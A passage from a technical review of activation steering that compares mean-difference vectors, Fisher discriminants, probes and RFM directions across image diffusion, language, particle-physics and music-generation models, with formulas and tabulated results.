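1 / √(1 + 2ac + a²)

of the original activation. At a = 1, this is 71% for c = 0, 62% for c = 0.3 and 85% for c = −0.3. Two vectors of equal length can therefore reduce the differences between runs by different amounts, depending on how they lie relative to the activations. Wang and colleagues don't report these cosines for their two vectors.

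They also don't rescale the activation after adding the vector. But networks of this type normalise activations in groups of channels before many of their computations, which can have a similar effect.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied the effect of activation length in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They describe a steered activation by its length and its cosine γ with the steering direction. Simple classifiers could detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well after all activations were scaled to the same length, but could barely detect them from length alone. The information about these concepts therefore lies in the activation's direction.

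They then turned each activation until it reached a chosen γ, either keeping its length fixed or letting it grow. The strongest setting was γ = 0.7, close to the 0.71 produced by adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the activation. At this setting, keeping the length fixed often made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. Making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8, while target concept scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

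Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that steering strongly while keeping the activation's length fixed leaves too little room for the other information in it. The geometry is consistent with this. At γ = 0.7, the part at right angles to the steering direction has √(1 − 0.7²), or 71%, of the activation's original length. Making the whole activation 20% longer raises this to 86% of the original length.

Another of their comparisons gives less support to this idea. They added a fixed vector to every activation, with and without rescaling the sum to the activation's original length, and the two versions behaved very similarly. The effect of length therefore seems to depend on how the method distributes its edit across the tokens. All of these tests used the mean difference on text, and none measured how varied the outputs were. They make it plausible that a large edit crowds out other information, but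 they can't show whether the mean difference crowds out more than an RFM direction would.

### Amplification

Wang and colleagues' amplification step, with its factor of 8 for the kuvasz, can turn a small loss of variety into a large one.

To see how, we can split the normal estimate of the clean image into the average over all runs and a part u that is specific to this run, such as a dog about to sit. Suppose that steering adds a shared change g and keeps a fraction ρ of the specific part. The steered estimate then differs from the normal one by g − (1 − ρ)·u. Amplifying this by s gives a specific part of

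[1 − s·(1 − ρ)]·u

With s = 8, amplification turns a 5% loss in the steered estimate into a 40% loss. A 12.5% loss removes the specific part completely, and a larger loss reverses it.

This could also explain how two similar treatments lead to very different grids. To use invented numbers, if the RFM direction kept 98% of what was specific to each run and the mean difference kept 90%, amplification by a factor of 8 would leave 84% in the first case and 20% in the second. A real network doesn't respond so simply, and skip connections from earlier blocks also preserve much of what is specific to a run, as the replacement experiment by Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues suggests. But with that much amplification, even a small difference between the vectors could matter.

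Classifier-free guidance has the same trade-off. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues note that stronger guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces their diversity.

### Did the mean difference get a fair setting?

If size and amplification affect variety, the result may depend heavily on the settings. Wang and colleagues chose different ones for each of their four ImageNet classes:

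| Target | Steering strength | Amplification | Steering at noise levels below | Accuracy with full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 0.5 | 12 | 30 | 83.2% |
| Kuvasz | 1.0 | 8 | 80 | 30.5% |
| Hamster | 0.5 | 4 | 80 | 91.8% |
| Tandem bicycle | 1.0 | 12 | 80 | 97.7% |

The best settings evidently vary from class to class, even for vectors of the same kind. Wang and colleagues report no separate search for the best mean-difference settings. If they used the settings that suited the RFM direction, the mean-difference steering may have been too strong, which could partly explain the repeated pose.

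The push may also have been much longer than the actual gap between the classes. Im and Li's proof that the mean difference is the best fixed vector applies to the mean difference at its natural length. If we add k times that vector, the average squared error becomes

E‖Δ − k·δ‖² = E‖Δ‖² + k(k − 2)·‖δ‖²

where Δ is the change that an individual example needs and δ is the average of these changes. The error is smallest at k = 1. At k = 2 it is back to the value without steering, and beyond that the push does more harm than good by this measure. Wang and colleagues scale the vector to the length of the activation and don't report how long the kuvasz mean difference was before scaling. If it was less than half as long as the activation, their push was in the range where the proof gives no reason to prefer the mean difference over leaving the activation alone.

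Weaker steering would probably have given more varied poses, but it might also have produced fewer kuvaszes. In the two-dimensional example, moving the breed coordinate by one unit changes the pose by three units along the mean difference and by only 0.08 along the Fisher discriminant, whatever the steering strength. If the real vectors are similar, tuning the strength could reduce the repetition, but the mean difference would still change the pose far more than the RFM direction for the same change in breed.

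## Whether the direction that separates classes best also steers best

The example of pose and breed suggests that steering improves when the direction is adjusted for the spread within classes, while the argument from filters and patterns supports using the plain mean difference. In three language models, Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

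### From the probe to the mean difference

Each direction in the range has the form

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where λ is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. The symbol ∝ leaves the length open, and Sadeghi and Becker scale every vector to length one. As λ grows from zero, the direction turns from the Fisher discriminant toward the mean difference.

They give λ in multiples of τ = tr(Σ)/d, the average within-class variance per dimension, because raw values aren't comparable across models. τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. In the earlier example with variances of 16 and 1, τ is 8.5. The Fisher discriminant gives the second coordinate 8 times the weight of the first. This ratio falls to 1.3 at λ = τ and 0.59 at λ = 10τ, compared with 0.5 in the mean difference. A moderate λ therefore removes most of the Fisher correction.

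There are fewer examples than dimensions, so in many directions the examples of a class appear not to vary at all. As λ shrinks, w_λ concentrates on the part of the mean difference that lies in those directions, so it doesn't quite reach the Fisher discriminant.

### Comparing at an equal side effect

A vector can look better just because it disturbs the model more, which was a weakness of the TruthfulQA comparison by Li and colleagues. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at the same side effect, which they define as

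K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p) over neutral sentences

Here p₀ is the model's distribution over the next token without steering, and p is the same distribution with steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much p differs from p₀ and is zero if they are the same. The neutral sentences are 200 sentences from Wikipedia.

For each model and concept, they measure K for the mean difference at a strength of one tenth of the activation's length (one hundredth in Gemma). They try every other direction at six strengths and interpolate to estimate its effect at the same K. A direction that hardly disturbs neutral text can therefore be applied more strongly. K covers only the next token of unrelated sentences, so directions matched on K may still disturb the task itself by different amounts.

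Sadeghi and Becker steered LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), each at one layer a little below the middle. For truthfulness, they computed the directions from true and false answers to half of the TruthfulQA questions. On the other half, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one.

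For sentiment, they used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from Yelp. They gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and compared the probability of eight positive words, such as "great", with that of eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

### Where detection and steering peak

Detection worked best at or near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The AUROC at the mean difference was only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. For the "best intermediate" column, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one part of the test data and measured its effect on another part.

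| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | With matched texts | Effect of best intermediate | With matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
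| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. The largest gain over it was 9.6%, in Qwen, just short of the 10% threshold that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

Sentiment gave different results at first, when the probe used up to 120 words of each review but steering acted at the end of a prompt containing only the first 24. The best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short text for both, the intermediate direction's gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

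The same control gave an odd result for truthfulness in Gemma. A direction that was among the best probes steered 30% better than the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 87% better. Most of this advantage arose because the mean difference steered less well than before. Sadeghi and Becker had removed an instruction from the steering prompt to match the texts, and without it the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Steering still peaked at a larger λ than detection did.

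This ordering is the most stable result. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, and the ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early LLaMA layer where the mean difference didn't steer toward truthfulness at all. When they varied the allowed side effect from a quarter to four times its usual size, the best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond.

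The size of the mean difference's advantage varies much more. At two later layers of Qwen, the direction at 10τ moved the truthfulness margin more than the mean difference did (0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.13 and 0.09). All four effects are well below the 0.60 that the mean difference reached at the main layer.

The mean difference also had a smaller advantage over the probe for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward answering "I don't know" and measured how often each model abstained on questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The mean difference raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while the probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points.

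### Why a good probe can steer badly

A simple model explains most of the steering curve. Suppose that only the part of the push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Then

effect of w_λ / effect of δ ≈ (a_λ / a_δ) · cos(w_λ, δ)

where a_λ and a_δ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the same side effect. At the probe end of the range, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the probe could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference before it disturbed neutral text as much. The extra strength didn't make up for the poor alignment. Across the whole range, the predicted and measured curves had correlations between 0.91 and 1.00.

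The prediction is too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where the part of the push at right angles to the mean difference also helped. In Gemma, it is too low in every case. Gemma's mean difference barely detects either concept, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, because much of its length lies in directions that neither detect the concept nor steer toward it.

In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker translated the sentiment mean differences of LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma's activations, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The translated vectors had slightly negative cosines with Gemma's own mean difference (−0.17 and −0.02), yet had 72% and 70% of its effect. A mean difference can therefore steer even if much of it is irrelevant, as long as the irrelevant part has little effect on later layers.

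Probes have a related problem, since a direction can help to detect a concept without affecting what the later layers do. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests this by finding the directions that most influence later layers and restricting the probe to them throughout training. The restricted probes detected the concepts about as well as unrestricted ones, and steering improved by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. They often steered about as well as the mean difference.

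A signal can be easy to detect without giving reliable control over the model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma that detected whether earlier gains and losses had been realised, but steering along it didn't reliably change how much risk the model took.

Good steering directions can also come from probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicting instructions in Llama 3.1, such as one asking for JSON and another for plain text. A direction built from class averages best separated the cases in which the model had followed the system's instruction from those in which it hadn't. But the direction that controlled which instruction the model followed was the average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict and none able to control the choice alone.

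### Cleaning up the mean difference

If the mean difference steers well but contains unwanted features, we can try to remove those features and keep the rest. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, do this with examples of several other concepts. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, has four steps:

1. The program computes the centroid μ_c of every concept and the average of these centroids, μ_G. The target's displacement is δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.
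2. For each concept, it computes the scatter around the common centre, S_c = Σ_c + δ_c·δ_cᵀ. This is large in a direction if the concept's examples vary a lot along it or if their centroid is far from the centre.
3. It subtracts r times the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter, A = S_t − r·S_other, and takes the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix W.
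4. It keeps only the part of the displacement that lies in the space of these eigenvectors, v = W·Wᵀ·δ_t.

Unlike the Fisher discriminant, Contrastive Covariance Steering can keep a direction in which the target's examples vary a lot, if the other concepts vary much less along it. If there are only two classes and r = 1, the two displacements cancel in A, which leaves the target's covariance minus the other class's. If the covariances were also equal, which is the case where the Fisher discriminant is the best detector, A would be zero and provide no basis for choosing a subspace.

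To test the method on data with an unwanted feature, Xenos and colleagues took ten concepts from AxBench and drew about 90% of the examples from a single cluster of topics. With these skewed examples, the plain displacement δ_t had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score with balanced examples. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave 0.583, so the projection achieved most of the benefit of that removal without requiring the topics to be known.

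The full benchmarks tested steering toward AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthful answers in three language models. Contrastive Covariance Steering beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In Gemma, its AxBench score was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary mean difference and 1.03 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Some of its other leads were narrow. On personality traits in Llama, it scored 83.1 and the next best method scored 82.9.

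Projection and the use of μ_G both contribute to the method's gain on AxBench. Projecting the ordinary mean difference raised its score by 0.28 to 0.36, and projecting the displacement from μ_G raised that score by 0.17 to 0.19. Even without projection, the displacement from μ_G did better than the ordinary mean difference, presumably because it compares the target with many other concepts rather than with a single set of neutral texts. About five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. Xenos and colleagues did not compare their method with the Fisher discriminant or with RFM directions.

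Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, amplify the useful features and leave the others as they are. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of many features, of which only a few are active at once. If aⱼ is the strength of feature j, they score the feature by

sⱼ = |average aⱼ with the concept − average aⱼ without it| / (sum of the two variances)

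They multiply the strengths of the k best features by a factor m, rebuild the activations and compute a new mean difference. Since they also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, the new vector is

δ′ = δ + (m − 1)·Σⱼ (difference in average aⱼ)·dⱼ

where the sum covers the k chosen features and dⱼ is the direction of feature j in the activation. The score sⱼ is, up to a constant, the size of the weight that the Fisher discriminant would give to feature j if the features varied independently. So the spread within classes determines which features to amplify, while the difference in averages determines how far to push each of them.

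Zhao and colleagues tested the vectors on six concepts in Llama 3.1, including sycophancy and political speech, with 50 prompts for each. They counted how many more answers showed the concept with steering than without. The average gain rose from 19% with the ordinary mean difference to 26% with the improved one, and from 10% to 19% for a linear probe, so the improved probe only matched the ordinary mean difference. On corrigibility, the improved mean difference produced just one more answer showing the concept than the ordinary one. They also searched over up to 35 combinations of k and m, settings that the ordinary vectors don't have, and this search may account for some of the improvement.

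### Moving the mass of a particle

These experiments measure the steering effect with judges or word probabilities. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) steered ShellFlow, a network whose output has exact physical properties. ShellFlow generates the particles that come out of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Pairs of muons, heavier relatives of the electron, often come from the decay of a Z boson. Their combined mass is then close to 91 GeV, which produces a peak in the mass spectrum. The goal was to move this peak without changing the rest of the spectrum.

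They first tried a mean difference and a linear probe computed from activations. Both changed the spectrum, but not in a way that made physical sense. They then worked with gradients. For each muon pair, they computed g, the direction in which a small change in the activation raises the logarithm of the pair's mass fastest, and scaled it to length one. Let m_Z and m_rest be the average gradients for pairs near the Z peak and for all others, K_Z and K_rest the covariances of the gradients, and M_Z and M_rest the averages of g·gᵀ. They compared three vectors:

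- the mean difference, m_Z − m_rest
- the Fisher discriminant, (K_Z + K_rest)⁻¹(m_Z − m_rest)
- the Fukunaga–Koontz direction, which is the ξ that maximises ξᵀM_Zξ / ξᵀ(M_Z + M_rest)ξ

Urquía-Calderón and colleagues chose the strengths so that all three directions moved the Z peak by a similar amount. They measured how much the number of pairs changed, on average, in each part of the spectrum below 60 GeV, which should have stayed the same. For the largest shift toward lower masses, the change was 11% with the Fukunaga–Koontz direction, 36% with the mean difference and 72% with the Fisher discriminant.

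For a push of the same length, the mean difference should move the peak nearly four times as far as the Fukunaga–Koontz direction and more than seven times as far as the Fisher discriminant. But it accounts only for averages, so pairs outside the peak can shift strongly in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. The Fisher discriminant limits how much the responses of these pairs vary, but lets them all shift together. The Fukunaga–Koontz direction limits both the variation and the shared shift by keeping M_rest small.

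M_Z has the same form as the AGOP that RFMs use, but its gradients come from the network's output rather than from a classifier trained on activations, so they directly estimate the effect of changing the activations. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about ordinary steering vectors, but it shows that correcting for spread can worsen the side effects of steering.

### How this fits with the kuvasz result

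The best probes usually steered worse than the mean difference in the language-model experiments, but the learned direction steered better in the kuvasz experiment. Both results can be right for several reasons.

One difference is how closely the classes in the data match apart from the concept. TruthfulQA has true and false answers to the same questions, and both sets of Yelp reviews are about the same kinds of businesses, so these classes differ in little else. Kuvasz photographs differ from the average ImageNet photograph in far more than breed. The planted-topic experiment of Xenos and colleagues shows how quickly a mean difference gets worse when its examples are unbalanced.

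Irrelevant features also do more harm in some networks than in others. Gemma's mean difference contained a lot of irrelevant material, but this hardly affected the behaviour that Sadeghi and Becker measured. In an image model, features such as pose, lighting and layout are visible in the output, so any unwanted part of the vector can change the picture.

The kuvasz test is also stricter than the sentiment test. The vector has to produce an animal that a classifier can tell apart from 999 other classes, including similar breeds, while a sentiment vector only has to make positive words more likely than negative ones.

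The size of the push may matter too. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at a strength of about 0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma, where the effect of a push is nearly proportional to its size. The push toward the kuvasz was roughly ten or more times as strong, even before amplification. Sadeghi and Becker's simple model of the steering curve may not hold for such large pushes.

Sadeghi and Becker did not test RFM directions, and we know where these would fall on their range only for the linear RFM that Cheng and colleagues analysed. For a single concept, it converges to a ridge probe with penalty λ′. This probe uses the total covariance instead of Σ, but the two differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ, which changes the probe's length but not its direction. The linear RFM therefore converges to the point λ = λ′ on Sadeghi and Becker's range, and its penalty determines whether it is closer to the best probes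 or to the best steering directions.

The RFM in the image experiment used a nonlinear kernel, so its direction might not lie on this range. But a learned direction isn't necessarily the best detector, and the kuvasz vector may correct the mean difference only partly, as the intermediate directions do. If so, its success wouldn't conflict with the finding that the best probes steer poorly.

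## Whether a fixed direction keeps working throughout generation

Researchers compute a steering vector from recorded activations but add it to activations that arise during steering, which it may not suit. Wang and colleagues at first suggested this mismatch as a reason for the mean difference's low kuvasz accuracy, then dropped the suggestion. They tested how well RFM directions carry over from one noise level to another but report no such test for the mean difference.

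### Recorded and generated activations

In a diffusion model, the activations used to learn a direction and the activations it is added to differ mainly in noise level. Wang and colleagues learn the kuvasz direction at a noise level of 0.59 but start adding it near a level of 80, where the noise is about 80 times as strong as the picture. The network also receives the noise level as an input, so it can compute different things at different steps.

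Steering itself widens the gap. Without steering, a well-trained network and a fine-grained sampler produce noisy pictures that have the same distribution as real photographs with equal noise added. Steering breaks this match because each push changes the picture the network receives at the next step. After fifty steps, that picture may not resemble any noised photograph.

In text generation, which has no noise level, the position in the answer has a similar effect. Researchers usually record activations on finished texts. During generation, the first steered activation follows an ordinary prompt, but by the hundredth token (a word or word piece), the model is also computing from ninety-nine tokens that it wrote under steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* raises the related possibility that the geometry of activations changes from one kind of text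 to another, so a direction learned on some topics or styles works unreliably on new ones.

The flow method of Jin and colleagues learned pushes that vary from token to token. The pushes were similar for neighbouring tokens, and more similar between two prompt tokens or two answer tokens than between a prompt token and an answer token. Unlike a fixed vector, input-dependent methods like this one can respond to changes during generation.

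### What a probe can detect at each noise level

Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the network's activations, to find out where class information is available. They used 10,000 samples and collected activations in two ways. They added noise to real images and ran the network once on each, and they also recorded activations while the network generated images from pure noise.

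On noised real images, the probes were right about 10% of the time at high noise, which is chance, and more than 80% at low noise. On the sampling trajectories, they were already right about 35% of the time at the earliest steps.

This happens because the probes predict different things, even though the network's input is almost pure noise in both cases at the highest noise levels. On a noised photograph, the probe must identify the class of a picture that the noise has almost completely hidden, while on a trajectory it must predict the class of the picture that the network will generate. Wang and colleagues point out that the starting noise already determines this picture, and a linear probe can detect some of the outcome in advance.

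Activations from trajectories would therefore contain class information at noise levels where activations from noised photographs contain almost none. But recording 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps takes 100,000 runs of the network, whereas each photograph takes one. So Wang and colleagues learn their directions from photographs at low noise and reuse them at higher noise levels.

### Transfer and timing on CIFAR-10

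To check whether one direction can reasonably be reused throughout generation, Wang and colleagues learned RFM directions at many noise levels and computed the cosine similarity between them. Directions from low noise levels, such as the 0.21 they use on CIFAR-10, aligned well with those from intermediate levels. The agreement was strongest in a block before the network's narrowest point and weakest at that point. Directions from the highest noise levels differed from these. However, a photograph's class is hardly detectable under that much noise, so a predictor trained on such images may have fitted mostly noise. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the best direction changes at those levels.

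They also steered with directions learned at noise levels between 0.6 and 5. Accuracy was fairly stable for directions learned at levels up to 2 and somewhat lower for those learned at 5.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested when steering has to happen. They steered toward airplanes with the RFM direction alone and generated 256 images for each setting.

| Steps with steering | Airplanes |
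|---|---|
| Full window | 94.3% |
| Second half of sampling | 90.2% |
| First half of sampling | 24.2% |
| Only near the noise level used for training | 13.4% |

The second half starts at a noise level of about 3.3, so most of the effect on accuracy comes from below that level. The first-half result of 24.2% is clearly above the 10% expected if the model drew all classes equally often, since the standard error is under 3 percentage points, though Wang and colleagues call it barely above random.

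The last row is the most surprising, because a direction should fit best at the noise level where it was learned. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect must accumulate over many steps. Accuracy rose from 35.2% with 10 late steps to 60.8% with 20, 75.6% with 30 and 90.2% with 50. But the longer windows also start earlier, so part of the gain may come from steering before the picture is settled. At a noise level of 0.21 the picture is nearly finished, and even a perfect direction could do little to turn a frog into an airplane.

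These tests measured only the class of the image. Steering in the first half might change the layout or pose without producing many more airplanes. This possibility matters for the kuvasz because steering there began at a noise level of 80, and Wang and colleagues report no timing test for the kuvasz with either direction.

### The Gaussian model with noise

Wang and colleagues extend their analysis of two Gaussian classes to noisy data. Dividing the noisy mixture by its signal weight gives

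x = x₀ + σₜ·ε

The noise has an average of zero and doesn't depend on the class, so the class centroids stay where they are. It adds a variance of σₜ² in every direction, which turns the within-class covariance into Σ + σₜ²·I. Repeating the derivation of the log-odds with this covariance gives the ideal discriminant at noise level σₜ:

wₜ = (Σ + σₜ²·I)⁻¹δ

This has the same form as Sadeghi and Becker's range of directions, with λ = σₜ². Wang and colleagues use the model to explain why a learned direction stays stable as noise increases.

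In this model, the mean difference is δ at every noise level, so its direction doesn't change. The model therefore can't explain why the mean difference would transfer worse than the RFM direction. Both conclusions also follow from the formula, though Wang and colleagues don't draw them.

The discriminant, by contrast, turns toward the mean difference as noise grows. The earlier two-axis example, where the first coordinate is pose and the second is breed, shows this. The class centres differ by (1.5, 0.5), and the variances are 9 and 0.25.

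| σₜ² | Ideal discriminant, scaled to length one | Cosine with noise-free discriminant | Cosine with mean difference | AUROC of ideal discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.08, 1.00) | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 10 | (0.85, 0.53) | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 100 | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Without noise, the discriminant points mostly along breed because breed varies so little within a class. At σₜ² = 100, the total variances are 109 for pose and 100.25 for breed. Because these are almost equal, the discriminant is nearly the same as the mean difference, (0.95, 0.32), and points mostly along pose.

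The table also fits the two findings on CIFAR-10. A direction learned at low noise stays close to the ideal one for a while and then moves away from it, and even the best detector approaches chance as noise increases.

If the best steering direction at each step were the best detector at that noise level, the mean difference would be close to ideal in the early steps, which also set the image's layout. That assumption is doubtful, because the best detectors steered poorly in the language-model tests. Even so, a discriminant computed from clean images isn't automatically the right vector for a noisy one.

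In a real network, the noise passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the steered block. It may add more variance in some directions of the activation than in others, and the distance and direction between the class centroids can change. The mean difference might therefore rotate, even though it can't in the model. Computing it at several noise levels would show whether it does.

### Noise alignment

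Because noised photographs reveal so little about their class at high noise, Wang and colleagues rely on noise alignment there. This pixel correction starts from a simple estimate of the clean picture:

D_c(x; σₜ) = μ_c + V_c·diag(λⱼ / (λⱼ + σₜ²))·V_cᵀ·(x − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average image of class c, the columns of V_c are the principal components of the class's images, and λⱼ is the variance along component j. The formula subtracts the class average from the noisy image, shrinks the difference along each component, and adds the average back. If the class's images were Gaussian, this would be the best estimate of the clean image.

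A second estimate, D_all, uses the average and components of all images. The guidance signal is the difference between the two:

gₜ = D_c(x; σₜ) − D_all(x; σₜ)

The sampler adds a multiple of gₜ to the network's own clean-image estimate.

For a component with variance 4, the shrinkage factor is 4/(4 + σₜ²). It keeps 80% of the difference at a noise level of 1 but only about 4% at 10. As σₜ grows, the noise in x grows in proportion to σₜ, while the factor falls roughly as 1/σₜ². Their product goes to zero, so each estimate approaches its average image and

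gₜ → μ_c − μ_all

This is the class mean minus the overall mean, computed from pixels. The same kind of vector did badly in activation space. At very low noise, if we keep all the components, both estimates approach the current picture, so the correction disappears.

The formula for intermediate noise is also informative. If the class and the full set of images had the same covariance Σ, then

gₜ = σₜ²·(Σ + σₜ²·I)⁻¹(μ_c − μ_all)

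This direction points along the ideal discriminant of the Gaussian model, with the means and covariance computed from pixels. So in this simplified case, noise alignment recalculates the direction at every noise level, while RFM steering uses one direction for the whole window.

On CIFAR-10, noise alignment alone produced the target class 62% of the time with a coefficient of 3. Raising the coefficient to 8 increased this to 80% but worsened FID from 99 to 120. RFM steering alone reached 94.8%, and adding noise alignment raised this only to 96.6%.

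The benefit varied more on ImageNet. In a transformer-based model, noise alignment alone produced nematodes 46.9% of the time, but each of the other three targets less than 3% of the time. Nematode photographs may look more alike than photographs of dogs or bicycles, which would make their average more informative. In the original ImageNet model, Wang and colleagues got their highest accuracy on the tandem bicycle, for which they turned noise alignment off.

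### Reusing a mean difference across denoising steps

Mean differences can transfer well in some image models. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) steered Flux.1, a transformer that makes images from text, by editing the activations of the prompt's tokens, not those of the image. For each concept, they generated images from pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, using the same starting noise for both, and computed a mean difference for every text token.

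One test used steering to remove the cartoon dog Snoopy from pictures made in four denoising steps. CLIP, a network that compares images with text, scored how closely each picture matched its prompt, so a lower score meant better removal. The score was 28.0 without steering and 18.7 with it, whether each step had its own vector or all four used the vector from the first step.

The vectors also worked in a slower version of the model that takes 28 steps. When Konovalova and colleagues used them to suppress nudity there, a detector found 156 exposed body parts, compared with 605 without steering and 152 with vectors from the slower model itself.

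But the four-step test was easier to pass than it looks, because the reused vector could have been quite wrong in the later steps without affecting the result. Steering only the first two steps gave a Snoopy score of 18.8, almost as good as steering all four. Steering only the last two gave 26.5, the same as steering only a summary of the prompt and not the text tokens.

This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern, in which the later steps had most of the effect. The location of the edit probably explains the difference. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis in which the text tokens' share of the influence on the output fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth. Wang and colleagues edit image activations, which continue to affect the picture.

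Other researchers avoid the problem by computing a new mean difference for each denoising step. CASteer does this for images, and *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) does it for sound. Each vector is still the same for every input, but it only has to work at one noise level.

### Steering music one step at a time

The same problem arises in a network that generates music one token at a time, because each new token depends on the steered music before it. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) applies RFMs to one such network, MusicGen, in a method called MusicRFM.

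They learned directions from simple synthetic clips with labels such as a note, a chord type or a scale. They averaged each clip's activations over its whole length before training the RFM, but during generation they added the direction to the activations of single steps in new pieces.

The table shows what happened when they steered toward one of the twelve notes.

| Steering strength | Note accuracy, by probe | Target note strongest in the sound | Fréchet distance |
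|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.23 | 18.5% | 0.113 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 34.5% | 0.130 |
| 0.45 | 0.68 | 52.5% | 0.138 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 66.5% | 0.180 |

The Fréchet distance measures how far the steered music is from MusicGen's unsteered music, as FID does for images. The direction clearly carried over to generated music, but stronger steering moved the music further from what the model normally produces. Accuracy increases less when measured from the sound itself than when measured with probes trained on the same synthetic clips as the steering directions.

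Other attributes were much harder to steer. RFM probes recognised scales in the synthetic clips with 95.6% accuracy, but at the highest steering strength, they classified the music as having the target scale only 17.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. For chord progressions, the figures were 94.3% for recognition, 11.4% for steering and 5.3% for chance. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues note that averaging over a clip discards the order of events. A constant push is also poorly suited to producing a chord progression, which needs different notes at different times.

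They found that the usual RFM recipe, with equal pushes in all 48 layers at every step, damaged the music. In tests on notes, it reached 96.4% accuracy but gave a Fréchet distance of 0.599. They tried three ways to make the steering gentler:

- **Layer selection.** Steering only the 12 layers with the best detectors gave 88.2% accuracy and a distance of 0.225. They also tried weighting all layers by detection score, which kept accuracy at 96.1% but only reduced the distance to 0.465.
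- **Random gating.** At each step, the program adds the vector with probability p and otherwise leaves the activation alone. With p = 0.3, accuracy was 69.7% and the distance was 0.118.
- **Schedules.** The steering strength rises, fades or oscillates over the course of the piece. One note can fade out while another fades in.

Random gating with p = 0.3 also cuts the average push to 30% of full size. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues don't compare it with a steady push of that size, so we can't tell whether the randomness itself helps. The runs in the table above used both layer weighting and random gating.

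The schedules that varied the steering strength during generation give more direct evidence on whether a direction keeps working. A probe's score for the target note rose and fell with the steering strength, which suggests that the vector still had an effect late in the piece and that the effect weakened as the strength fell. However, the probe reads the network's activations, so if steering was on when it read them, the added vector itself would have raised the score.

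The timing of the push affected quality somewhat. Over 1,500 steps, a linear fade and a linear rise apply the same total push, but the fade did better, with a Fréchet distance of 0.321 compared with 0.358. An exponential fade gave the lowest distance, 0.229, though its average push was about a third of the starting strength, compared with half for the linear schedules.

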